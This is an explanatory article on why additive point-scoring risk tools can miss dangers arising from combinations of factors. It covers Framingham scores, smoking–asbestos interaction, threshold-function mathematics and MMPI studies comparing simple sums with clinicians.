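# Why additive point-scoring risk tools may miss dangers that arise from combinations of factors

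## How point-scoring tools work and what it means for risk factors to combine

A point-scoring risk tool turns several facts about a person, project or system, called factors, into one number. The user looks up the points for each factor and adds them. If the total reaches a cut-off, the tool calls for action. Doctors use such tools to decide whom to treat, lenders to decide whom to lend to, and some public bodies to decide how closely to review an automated system before it goes into use. The score is additive because each factor adds a fixed number of points, whatever the other factors are.

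Point-scoring tools give each risk factor a fixed number of points and add them up, which makes the tools quick to use and easy to check. But because the sum counts each factor separately, it may miss dangers that arise only when certain factors occur together. Whether it does depends on how the factors combine and on the scale on which the designer adds the points.

### The parts of a score

NHLBI's *Coronary Disease Risk Prediction Score Sheet for Men*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, is a typical point-scoring tool. It is based on the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of a Massachusetts population. The sheet divides six factors into levels and assigns points to each level: age, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol (a type associated with lower risk), blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. Points for age range from -1 for men aged 30 to 34 to 7 for men aged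 70 to 74, and smoking adds 2 points.

A 52-year-old man gets 3 points for his age, 2 for smoking, 1 for total cholesterol of 220, 1 for HDL cholesterol of 40, 2 for blood pressure of 145/85 and 0 for not having diabetes, which makes 9 in total. A second table converts totals into the chance of coronary heart disease within ten years, and 9 points correspond to 20%. An otherwise identical non-smoker would have 7 points and a risk of 13%.

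The tool needs at least one cut-off so that a doctor can use the percentage to decide what to do. *Estimating 10-Year Risk for Men and Women* (2018), a handout from the Preventive Cardiovascular Nurses Association, uses a related version of the Framingham score. Its two cut-offs divide people into those with a ten-year risk under 10%, from 10 to 20%, and over 20%.

On the men's sheet, an HDL level of 60 or more scores -2 points, which cancels the 2 points for smoking. A smoker with high HDL therefore gets the same total, and the same estimated risk, as an otherwise identical non-smoker with middling HDL. This is compensation, where a low score on one factor offsets a high score on another.

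Designers set point values in two ways, one of which is expert judgement. In *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant*, Apgar (1953) scored newborns 0, 1 or 2 on each of five signs one minute after birth: respiration, pulse, colour, muscle tone and response to stimuli. According to *The Apgar score has survived the test of time* (2005), Apgar had considered several signs and kept five that delivery-room staff could easily learn to assess. Apgar chose to score the signs on the same scale, so muscle tone counts as much as pulse.

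The other way is to fit the points to records of what happened to people, often with logistic regression. The model multiplies each factor's value by a coefficient estimated from the data, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability, as *Visualizing Risk Prediction Models* explains. The coefficients are awkward decimals, so designers usually simplify them. For a score that predicts a viral kidney disease after transplants, *Development of BK polyomavirus-associated nephropathy risk prediction in kidney transplant recipients* divided every coefficient by the smallest one and rounded to the nearest whole number. With this method, coefficients of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3 would become 1, 2 and 3 points.

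The Framingham researchers used a slightly longer procedure, which *A method to construct a points system to predict cardiovascular disease* summarises. They fitted a survival model, picked a reference value for each level of a risk factor (34.5 years for the ages 30 to 39, say), and measured how far each level was from a zero-point base level in the model's units. They then decided how many of those units one point should represent.

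Rounding to whole-number points loses some information, though often little. In *Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score*, a study of blood clots after hip-fracture surgery, rounding lowered a standard measure of accuracy from 0.83 to 0.81. This measure is the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen patient who had a clot above one who did not.

### Interaction depends on the scale

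Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, illustrate this with an invented disease. People with neither factor have a 4% risk. Factor A alone adds 4 percentage points, for a risk of 8%, and factor B alone adds 8, for a risk of 12%. If the factors do not interact on the risk scale, people with both have a risk of 4 + 4 + 8 = 16%.

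Suppose the observed risk with both is 20%. The combination then accounts for 4 percentage points that the separate effects do not explain, and Kowall and colleagues call this synergism. At 13% there would be a shortfall of 3, or antagonism. The general measure is

interaction on the risk scale = (risk with both) − (risk with A alone) − (risk with B alone) + (risk with neither),

and a result of zero means no interaction.

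Comparing the same figures as ratios leads to a different conclusion. Factor A doubles the baseline risk and factor B triples it, so if the ratios multiply, people with both should have six times the baseline risk, or 24%. An observed risk of 20% is below that. Using odds gives another answer. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4.

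| How the separate effects combine | Risk with both factors if there is no interaction |
|---|---|
| Increases in risk add | 16% |
| Odds ratios multiply | about 22% |
| Risk ratios multiply | 24% |

VanderWeele and Knol (2014) point out in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the risk scale, the ratio scale, or both. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that two factors interact unless they know which scale it refers to.

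The most important scale for scoring tools is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because logistic regression adds the contributions of risk factors on that scale. Adding the logarithms of numbers corresponds to multiplying the numbers themselves. If each point represents a doubling of the odds, two points represent a fourfold increase and three points an eightfold increase.

If the baseline risk is again 4% (odds of 1 to 24) and three factors each double the odds, one factor raises the risk to 7.7% (2 to 24), two raise it to 14.3% (4 to 24), and all three raise it to 25% (8 to 24). The first factor adds less than 4 percentage points and the third adds almost 11. Adding three separate increases in risk would have predicted about 15%. The combined risk is higher than that even though the score gives one point per factor and has no special term for any combination.

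The Framingham conversion table has the same upward curve. Smoking's 2 points raise the estimated risk from 3% to 4% for a man whose other points total 0, and from 25% to 37% for a man whose other points total 10. Adding points therefore does not require assuming that the risks themselves simply add up.

### Smoking and asbestos

Lung cancer among asbestos workers is the standard real example of risk factors combining. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published the classic figures in 1979, comparing insulation workers with men who had no occupational exposure to asbestos. *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates*, a teaching page from Virginia Commonwealth University, reproduces their table, which gives age-adjusted lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years.

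| | No history of smoking | History of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos exposure | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos exposure | 58 | 602 |

If the two excesses had simply added together, the rate for men with both exposures would have been about 170, but the actual rate was three and a half times that. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a later review, divides the 53-fold risk of the smoking asbestos worker into 1 part for the baseline, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for the interaction. The interaction therefore accounts for about seven-tenths of the danger on the risk scale.

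The interaction between asbestos and smoking almost disappears on a logarithmic scale. Asbestos alone multiplied the death rate by 5.17 and smoking alone by 10.85. Multiplying the two gives 56, close to the 53 observed in men exposed to both. If one point stands for a doubling of the death rate, asbestos is worth 2.4 points and smoking 3.4, for a total of 5.8, compared with an observed 5.7. Because these deaths were rare, using odds instead of rates would give nearly the same result. An additive score with well-chosen points would therefore have described these men very closely.

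Later studies give less clear-cut results. In *Asbestos, asbestosis, smoking, and lung cancer*, Markowitz and colleagues (2013) traced deaths from 1981 to 2008 among 2,377 North American insulators and some 54,000 other blue-collar men. Asbestos alone multiplied lung cancer mortality by 3.6, smoking alone by 10.3, and both together by 14.4, which is close to the result of adding the two separate increases. Asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos, multiplied mortality by 7.4 in nonsmokers and by 36.8 in smokers. The figure for smokers is well above what addition would give but well below the product of the separate effects.

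Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues (2015), in *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, pooled ten case-control studies and found odds ratios of 1.70 for asbestos alone, 5.65 for smoking alone and 8.70 for both. Adding the amounts by which the two separate ratios exceed 1 would give a combined ratio of 6.35, and multiplying the two ratios would give 9.6. The seven cohort studies in the same analysis gave a result closer to the additive one.

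Some populations are too small to show whether risks add or multiply. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reports no interaction on either scale for the asbestos miners of Quebec. That cannot be literally true if both asbestos and smoking cause lung cancer, so the data were probably too sparse to tell the two patterns apart. Lung cancer is rare in people who have never smoked, and most asbestos workers smoked.

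The choice of scale also affects decisions about whom to help first. VanderWeele and Knol use another data set, from 1986, in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Asbestos added 3.55 percentage points to a smoker's risk and only 0.56 to a non-smoker's, so they conclude that clearing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Comparing ratios would suggest starting with non-smokers' homes, because asbestos multiplied the risk by about 6 in non-smokers and by less than 5 in smokers. Users of a tool that adds log-odds can still set the right priorities here if they first convert the totals back into risks.

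### Dangers that need several conditions at once

A conjunctive danger exists only when two or more named conditions hold together. Smoking and asbestos don't fit this definition, because each is dangerous alone. Kowall and colleagues give the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly process phenylalanine, a component of protein. Neither the genetic predisposition nor phenylalanine in the diet causes the disease by itself. Drunk driving comes close to the same pattern, since being drunk without driving and driving sober each carry only a small risk of a traffic accident.

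This kind of interaction remains on any scale. If neither condition alone changes the risk, each adds zero percentage points and multiplies both the risk and the odds by one. Whether the analyst adds or multiplies these effects, the predicted risk for a person with both conditions is the baseline risk. Points based only on the separate effects would therefore be zero for each condition. A designer can still give each condition points and set the cut-off so that only the two together reach it, but this works only within limits.

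Dangers that require two exposures together can also go unnoticed in data that resemble those for smoking and asbestos. VanderWeele and Knol distinguish statistical interaction, which is a property of group rates, from the case of an individual who would fall ill with both exposures but with neither one alone. A group may contain some such people and others whom one exposure alone would harm. The group's rates would then rise with each exposure separately, even though some members would be harmed only by the combination.

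### The maximum rule and the count rule

Many tools combine ratings without a weighted sum, or mix a sum with something else. A maximum rule takes the highest single rating as the overall rating. The NHLBI sheet uses this rule for one part of its sum. When the two blood pressure readings would earn different points, the user counts only the higher number of points. A man with a pressure of 135/95 would earn 1 point for the 135 and 2 for the 95, so he gets 2. Under a maximum rule, good ratings cannot compensate for a bad one, and several middling ratings cannot raise the result.

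A count rule is triggered when at least a set number of conditions hold, each counting equally. The US National Cholesterol Education Program's guidelines listed five major risk factors besides LDL cholesterol: smoking, high blood pressure, low HDL, a family history of early heart disease, and age. If a patient without existing heart disease or an equivalent condition had two or more of these, the guidelines called for calculating ten-year risk with the Framingham tables, which add up points. High HDL subtracted one from the count, so it could offset one risk factor.

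The three rules can rank the same cases differently. Suppose two projects are rated from 0 to 3 on three hazards, and the first gets 3, 0 and 0 while the second gets 1, 1 and 1. Adding the ratings gives both projects a score of 3. Taking the maximum ranks the first project higher, by 3 to 1, while counting the hazards rated above zero ranks the second higher, also by 3 to 1. These results don't depend on which hazards received the ratings. The cholesterol programme's rule counted smoking with high blood pressure as two, the same as smoking with a family history, and would have done so even if one pair were many times more dangerous than the other.

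## What a weighted sum with a cut-off can and cannot represent

Mathematicians have worked out exactly when points and a cut-off can separate dangerous combinations of factors from harmless ones. In the simplest setting, each factor is either present or absent. Each possible combination is a profile, so two factors give four profiles and four factors give 16. A rule classifies each profile as dangerous or harmless, and the designer wants the total to reach the cut-off for every dangerous profile and for no harmless one.

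Mathematicians call a rule for which such points exist a linear threshold function. The definition in Anthony (2026), *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, is short. Write x₁ = 1 if factor 1 is present and x₁ = 0 if it is absent, and so on for all n factors. The rule is a threshold function if there are weights w₁ to wₙ and a cut-off T such that a profile is dangerous exactly when

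w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T.

The weights may be fractions or negative numbers. *Trading Transforms of Non-weighted Simple Games and Integer Weights* (2021) notes that when no factor has a negative weight, whole-number points can represent every rule that decimals can. This holds only if the points are allowed to be large.

### Rules that a sum represents exactly

A weighted sum with a cut-off can represent a danger that requires all of A, B and C if each factor gets one point and the cut-off is 3. The same method works for any single danger that requires all of its conditions, however many there are. It also works for a count rule, "at least k of n", with a cut-off of k.

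Unequal points allow a weighted sum to represent more rules. If A is dangerous together with either B or C, then giving A 2 points and B and C 1 point each, with a cut-off of 3, reproduces the rule. A alone scores 2, B and C without A also score 2, and A with either B or C scores 3.

A weighted sum can make a factor indispensable. Freixas, Freixas and Kurz (2016), in *Characterization of threshold functions*, give the United Nations Security Council as an example. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes no. Leaving abstentions aside, 7 points for each permanent member, 1 for each of the other ten and a cut-off of 39 represent this rule. All five permanent members and four others make 35 + 4 = 39. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen countries reach only 38. Whether other factors can compensate for a missing one therefore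 depends on the chosen points, not on adding as such. A designer can prevent compensation for a particular factor by giving that factor enough points.

### Two dangerous pairs

Problems arise when one total has to cover two separate dangers. Suppose an inspector checks a storeroom for bleach (A), ammonia (B), a wet floor (C) and a frayed power cable (D). Bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas when they mix, and a frayed cable on a wet floor can electrocute someone. For simplicity, the example assumes that every other pair, and each factor alone, is harmless. The rule for flagging a storeroom as dangerous is then "A and B, or C and D".

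No choice of points represents it. Call the points a, b, c and d. To catch both dangerous pairs, the designer needs

a + b ≥ T and c + d ≥ T.

To spare bleach on a wet floor, and ammonia near a frayed cable, the designer also needs

a + c < T and b + d < T.

Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2T. Adding the other two gives a + b + c + d < 2T. They cannot both be true, so at least one of these four profiles must fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. This holds for any points, including large, fractional or negative ones.

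Freixas and colleagues give a mirror image of this rule. A family of two parents and two children accepts a weekend plan if at least one parent and at least one child agree. Ann and Claire can pass a plan, and so can Bob and Dylan. But if the same four people regroup as the two parents and the two children, neither pair can. The same addition shows that no system of weighted votes can represent this rule. This pattern is common among physical hazards. For example, a fire needs at least one of several fuels and at least one of several ignition sources. Two fuels alone, or two ignition sources alone, do not start one.

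Both proofs use two dangerous profiles and two harmless ones, with each factor appearing as often in the dangerous pair as in the harmless pair. *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017) restates a theorem that a rule is a weighted sum with a cut-off exactly when no list of dangerous profiles matches an equally long list of harmless ones in this way. The lists may be longer than two and may repeat a profile. Freixas and colleagues trace the result to Elgot and Chow, who worked on electronic switching logic, and to Taylor and Zwicker, who restated it for voting in terms of trading members between coalitions.

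A designer can stop looking once the lists reach a known maximum length. Taylor and Zwicker's bound for n factors was 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 profiles on each side for four factors. Gvozdeva and Slinko lowered the four-factor bound to 80 in 2011, and *Trading Transforms of Non-weighted Simple Games and Integer Weights* gives a bound of 5 for the same case. For a small tool, a computer can run the full check.

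### What the wrong verdicts cost

Four factors, each present or absent, give 16 profiles. Each of the two dangerous pairs appears in four profiles, and one profile contains both pairs, so seven profiles are dangerous and nine are harmless. The table shows how four scoring schemes classify them.

| Points for A, B, C, D | Cut-off | Harmless profiles flagged | Dangerous profiles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
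| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

With one point per factor, all six pairs score 2, although only two of them are dangerous. A cut-off of 2 also flags the four harmless pairs, and a cut-off of 3 misses both dangerous ones. The unequal points in the last row misclassify only one profile, the fewest possible for any weighted sum, but they miss bleach with ammonia. Any weighted sum that flags both dangerous pairs also flags at least two harmless ones. The dangerous pairs, A–B and C–D, together contain each factor once, so their scores add up to the same total as those of A–C and B–D, or of A–D and B–C. If both dangerous pairs reach the cut-off, at least one pair in each of these harmless sets must reach it too.

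A scheme that misclassifies only one of the 16 profiles can still miss many dangerous storerooms, because some profiles are more common than others. Suppose each factor is present in 10% of storerooms, independently of the others. About 2% of storerooms are then dangerous. With one point per factor, a cut-off of 3 misses the 81% of dangerous storerooms that contain one dangerous pair and no other factor. A cut-off of 2 misses none, but 62% of the storerooms it flags are harmless. The scheme with a single wrong profile misses 41% of the dangerous storerooms.

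The inspector can avoid all of these errors by adding A and B, separately adding C and D, and acting if either subtotal reaches 2. More generally, Freixas and colleagues state that several weighted sums, each of which must reach its own cut-off, can represent any rule in which adding a factor never reverses a positive verdict. Such a rule may need many sums, and they cite the voting rules of the Council of the European Union as a real case that needs quite a few.

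### Why rescaling the total does not help

In the classic data on smoking and asbestos, most of the interaction disappeared on a logarithmic scale. But no conversion of the total, such as a logarithm or a square, can make a weighted sum with a cut-off represent the two-pairs rule, as long as the conversion keeps higher totals higher.

The reason is a reversal. Compare A with C while the other factor stays the same:

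| | Together with B | Together with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | dangerous | harmless |
| C | harmless | dangerous |

If A is worse than C when B is present, but C is worse than A when D is present, no weighted sum can produce both rankings. If each factor's points are written in lowercase, the first ranking requires a + b > c + b, and so a > c, while the second requires c + d > a + d, and so c > a. An order-preserving conversion of the totals can't fix this, because it changes the distances between totals but not their order.

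This gives a practical test for additivity. If exchanging one factor for another raises the danger in one setting and lowers it in another, no additive score can rank the cases correctly on any order-preserving scale. The test only requires comparing which cases are more dangerous, so it suits the many risk scores that are ordinal, meaning that the order of the values carries information but the gaps between them may not. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) lists triage ranks and letter grades as examples of such scales.

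Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) remind experimental psychologists of a 1978 article by Geoffrey Loftus, which implies that only crossover interactions cannot be removed by a change of scale. They suspect that most of the field has forgotten this. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains why, using a graph with one line for each level of a factor. If the lines do not cross, some order-preserving transformation can make them parallel. If they cross, no such transformation can remove the interaction, because the interaction determines the order of the values. Asbestos raised the death rate of both smokers and non-smokers, so the lines did not cross, but they do cross for the table above.

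Biologists use the same test to find interactions between genes. *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data* (Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues, 2017) considers two mutations, each present or absent, and ranks the four combinations by fitness, meaning expected contribution to the next generation. Sixteen of the 24 possible rankings prove that the two effects do not simply add, even without measured fitness values. Sometimes two comparisons are enough to prove this, as in the storeroom example. With three mutations there are 40,320 rankings, and at most 384 of them, fewer than 1%, are possible if the effects simply add.

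Crona and colleagues applied their method to four mutations in an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Other researchers had measured how fast bacteria with each of the 16 combinations grew when exposed to cefepime. For combinations that differed by one mutation, knowing which grew faster was enough to show an interaction among more than two mutations.

Passing the reversal test is weaker evidence than failing it. Since 1982, amending the Canadian constitution has required approval from at least seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half of the country's population. Exchanging one province for another never produces a reversal under this rule. With the old census figures that Freixas and colleagues use, Ontario and Quebec are always at least as useful to a coalition as any other province, and the other eight are interchangeable.

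No point system can reproduce Canada's rule that an amendment needs seven provinces with at least half the population. Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta and four smaller provinces can pass an amendment. If Ontario replaces British Columbia and Alberta, the coalition has 80% of the population but only six provinces, so it fails. Ontario with six smaller provinces can also pass an amendment. If British Columbia and Alberta replace Ontario, the coalition has eight provinces but only 37% of the population, so it fails. A point system would therefore have to give Ontario both fewer and more points than British Columbia and Alberta combined, which is impossible. A designer who compared only single factors would not find this contradiction.

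### How many rules a sum can represent

The two-pairs rule is one of many that weighted sums cannot represent. With n factors there are 2ⁿ profiles, and each can be dangerous or harmless, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules. Weighted sums can represent 14 of the 16 rules for two factors, 104 of the 256 for three and 1,882 of the 65,536 for four. These counts follow from a formula in *N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

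The two exceptions for two factors are "exactly one of A and B" and "both or neither". Both are odd rules for a danger, because adding a factor makes the situation worse in one case and better in another. Many of the rules that sums cannot represent are of this kind, so the raw share makes sums look worse than they are. Sums can represent a much larger share of the rules under which adding a factor never makes a dangerous profile harmless. The OEIS entry also gives the number of these rules that weighted sums can represent.

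| Factors | All rules | Share a sum can represent | Rules in which no factor lowers danger | Share a sum can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 88% | 6 | 100% |
| 3 | 256 | 41% | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2.9% | 168 | 89% |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 0.002% | 7,581 | 43% |

For up to three factors, a sum can represent every rule in which no factor lowers the danger. With four factors, there are 18 such rules that it cannot represent. Three are versions of the two-pairs rule, one for each way of dividing four factors into pairs, and three are versions of the family rule. The other twelve have a chain of dangerous pairs, such as A with B, B with C, and C with D. A sum cannot represent any of the 18 because two dangerous pairs can exchange members and become two harmless pairs.

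These shares count every possible rule equally, but the rules behind real dangers are not a random sample. The shares show how quickly the number of possible rules outgrows the number a weighted sum can represent. They don't measure how often a real danger follows a rule that a weighted sum can't represent.

The small number of additive rules also helps the designer, who needs few judgements to pick one out. Anthony proves that distinguishing a weighted-sum rule for n factors from all the others takes at most 2n well-chosen profiles, averaged over all such rules. For ten factors, that means about 20 verdicts out of 1,024. The remaining thousand or so follow from the assumption that the rule is additive, so nobody has to examine them. If that assumption is wrong, some of those verdicts may be wrong too.

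### Sums fitted to data

So far the designer has known which profiles are dangerous. If the designer instead derives the points from records of past cases, using a regression without terms for combinations, the points are based on each factor's separate effect, which is how much more often harm occurs when that factor is present.

If danger follows a weighted sum with a cut-off and all profiles are equally common, the overall frequency of danger and the separate effects of the factors are enough to distinguish that rule from every other possible rule. Chow proved this in 1961, and *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (2012) describes the theorem. For other kinds of rules, the separate effects may reveal nothing. For example, if danger arises when exactly one of A and B is present, each factor is present in half of the dangerous cases and half of the harmless ones, so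 both separate effects are zero. Psychologists know a version of this as Meehl's paradox.

The two-pairs rule lies between these extremes. Each of the four factors is present in five of the seven dangerous profiles, so every factor looks moderately risky. The same would be true if the dangerous pairs were A with C and B with D. A table of separate effects would be identical in both cases, so it could not show whether to keep the bleach away from the ammonia or from the wet floor.

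### How much of a conjunctive danger the separate effects explain

Statisticians often judge a fitted sum by the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that it explains. A share of 100% means the sum predicts every case exactly. When a danger arises only if several conditions occur together, this share depends heavily on how common those conditions are.

Suppose danger occurs exactly when all n factors are present, and each factor is present in a proportion p of cases, independently of the others. Danger then occurs with probability pⁿ. A yes-or-no outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so the variance of the danger is pⁿ(1 − pⁿ).

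When a given factor is present, danger occurs with probability p^(n−1), because the other n − 1 factors must be present too, and when it is absent, danger never occurs. The separate effect of each factor is therefore p^(n−1). Because the factors are independent, the weighted sum with the smallest squared errors gives each factor this weight.

Each factor has variance p(1 − p) and contributes that amount times the square of its weight. The n factors together contribute n·p^(2n−2)·p(1 − p), or n·p^(2n−1)·(1 − p). Dividing by the variance of the danger gives

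share explained by separate effects = n·p^(n−1)·(1 − p) / (1 − pⁿ).

For two factors this simplifies to 2p/(1 + p).

| Prevalence of each factor | How often both of two factors occur | Share explained, two factors | Share explained, three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 18% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 2% | 0.03% |

Each factor alone predicts danger well when both conditions are common, because a case that has one usually has the other. When both are rare, a case with one almost never has the other, so the danger depends almost entirely on the combination.

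A weighted sum can identify the danger even when the share is low. With two factors at a prevalence of 0.01, the fitted sum estimates the probability of danger at about 2% when both are present, 1% when one is present and roughly zero when neither is. The true figures are 100%, zero and zero. The estimates are badly wrong, but their order is right, so a cut-off at 1.5% would catch every dangerous case without a false alarm. A user who treated the estimates as true probabilities and acted only at 10% would never act.

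Conversely, the separate effects can explain a larger share of a rule's variance even when a sum with a cut-off cannot represent the rule. If all 16 profiles of the storeroom are equally common, the separate effects explain 57% of the variance of the two-pairs rule, compared with 18% for a single pair at a prevalence of 0.1. Yet a sum with a cut-off can represent the single pair exactly but not the two pairs.

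Logistic regression avoids some of these limits. If each factor adds enough points on the log-odds scale, the estimated risk can be close to 100% for cases with both factors and close to zero for the rest. But the data must contain cases with both. If each factor occurs independently in 1% of cases, both occur together in one case in 10,000, and a set of 5,000 records has a 61% chance of containing no such case. Each factor would appear harmless in a set without one. Showing statistically that two factors interact also generally takes far more data than finding the effect of a single factor.

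### Good average fit and the worst profile

Geneticists have the longest experience with sums that fit well despite known interactions. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) includes evidence from Australian twin studies of 86 human traits. The average correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so a simple sum of gene effects would predict this two-to-one ratio.

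Hill and colleagues argue that such results are expected even when genes interact strongly. Most gene variants are either rare or nearly universal in a population. When a variant is rare, nearly everyone who differs at that gene differs in the same way, so the variant's average effect captures most of the difference. The paper's calculations include exceptions, in which one combination of variants differs from all the rest. If the combination spans two genes, the genes' separate effects explain between 27% and 75% of the genetic variance, depending on how common the variants are. If it spans 100 genes, the share is zero to two decimal places. Hill and colleagues expect separate effects to explain little of the variance when every combination but one is favourable, which is the genetic counterpart of a danger that arises only when several rare conditions occur together.

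More recent measurements in yeast show a larger gap. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* describes a population bred from several parent strains and grown under ten conditions. After 72 hours, genetic differences accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in growth. The separate effects of the genes accounted for only 38% in a rich growth medium and 76% in cadmium chloride, the highest figure. Such a gap would be harder to see in twin studies of human traits, which have much more noise from the environment.

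Even when additive effects account for a large share of the variation in an outcome, this does not show that the underlying causes combine by addition. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits*, fitted three models to data on human height. The first treated gene effects as additive, the second assumed that the more common variant of each gene always dominates, and the third assumed that randomly chosen pairs of genes interact. Each model explained a substantial share of the variation, with somewhat higher estimates for the two non-additive models. Huang and Mackay conclude that whichever kind of effect enters the calculation first will account for most of the variance, so the size of its share does not show how the genes work.

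The more serious problem for a risk tool is that explained variance is an average over cases, so a rare profile barely affects it. Suppose two common hazards, each present in half of all projects, cause a loss of 1 unit each. Two rare conditions, each present in 1% of projects, are harmless alone but cause a loss of 5 units together. If all four are independent, a sum of separate effects explains 99.5% of the variance in losses. Yet for a project with both rare conditions and neither common hazard, it predicts a loss of about 0.1 units, when the actual loss is 5. For a project with only one common hazard, it predicts a loss of about 1 unit, so the tool would rate that project as roughly ten times worse.

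## Personality-test profiles and the record of simple sums

Psychologists have for decades tested sums of scores against rules that use combinations of scores. Much of their evidence comes from the single task of telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their answers to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a true-or-false questionnaire that scores each person on several scales. Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, for example through delusions. Neurosis was the term of the time for milder conditions such as persistent anxiety.

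### Two useless items that predict perfectly

In 1950 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Configural scoring*, which described how two test items can each have no predictive value alone but predict perfectly together. Suppose 100 patients and 100 healthy people answer two items as follows.

| | Item 2: true | Item 2: false |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1: true | 50 patients | 50 healthy people |
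| Item 1: false | 50 healthy people | 50 patients |

Half of the patients and half of the healthy people answer "true" to the first item, so the answer doesn't help to identify the patients. The same goes for the second item. But all of the patients and none of the healthy people give the same answer to both items.

Test designers often choose items by checking whether patients and healthy people answer them differently. Here neither item shows a difference, so a designer who screened them one at a time would throw away a perfect test. Adding the two items up would not help either, because "both or neither" is one of the two rules for two factors that no weighted sum can represent.

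Meehl's example was hypothetical, but real data can come close to it. *Analysis of Categorical Data with the R Package confreq* (Heine and Stemmler, 2021) reprints the psychologist Gustav Lienert's results on 65 student volunteers who had taken LSD. Clinicians rated each volunteer as above or below average on three symptoms: clouded consciousness, disturbed thinking and disturbed mood. Across the whole group, no two symptoms were related.

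| Disturbed thinking | Disturbed mood | Clouded | Not clouded |
|---|---|---|---|
| above average | above average | 20 | 3 |
| above average | below average | 1 | 10 |
| below average | above average | 4 | 15 |
| below average | below average | 12 | 0 |

Guessing "clouded" every time would be right for 37 of the 65 volunteers, and knowing just one of the other two symptoms would not improve on that. The best weighted sum of the two symptoms, with a cut-off, gets 48 right, while the rule "clouded if the other two symptoms match" gets 57. Both figures are somewhat too high because each rule was chosen and tested on the same 65 people.

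### A five-scale sum against 29 clinicians

Clinicians in the 1950s believed that MMPI profiles worked similarly, with the meaning of one scale depending on the others. Meehl wrote in 1959 that if they were right, adding up single scales should be a very poor substitute for reading the whole profile. He gathered the profiles of 861 male patients from seven hospitals and clinics, which had diagnosed 47% of them as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. He asked 29 clinical psychologists, 13 of them staff and 16 trainees, to rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

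Lewis Goldberg of the Oregon Research Institute used these data in 1965 to compare the clinicians, a large number of pattern rules and various simple sums. The best simple sum used five scales:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt.

The L scale measures a tendency to deny minor faults, and the other four were named after paranoia, schizophrenia, hysteria and psychasthenia, an old term for obsessive worry. All five scales have equal weight, but some are added and others subtracted.

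*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) lists the correlation between each method's results and the diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Method | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best-fitting weighted sum of all 11 scales | 0.46 |
| Five-scale sum | 0.44 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
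| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |

None of these methods was very accurate. Even the five-scale sum explained only about 19% of the variance in the diagnoses. But it did better than the typical clinician in six of the seven patient samples, and better than the most accurate clinician in four, even though Goldberg picked that clinician separately for each sample.

Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, recounts that none of the pattern rules Goldberg tried in 1965 did as well as the simple sums. In 1971 Goldberg tested 65 rules that clinicians commonly used, to see whether any explained something that a weighted sum had missed. Only one passed the usual test of statistical significance, and about three would be expected to pass by chance.

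The clinicians erred partly because they were inconsistent. A tired or distracted person may rate the same profile differently a second time, which a weighted sum never does. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's own ratings and used it in the clinician's place. The typical sum had a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical clinician.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also removes most of the inconsistency. This time the clinicians did slightly better, with the averaged ratings reaching 0.35 and the weighted sum fitted to them reaching 0.33. This suggests that the clinicians saw something real in the patterns, but too little to make up for the typical clinician's inconsistency.

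### Why rough weights are often good enough

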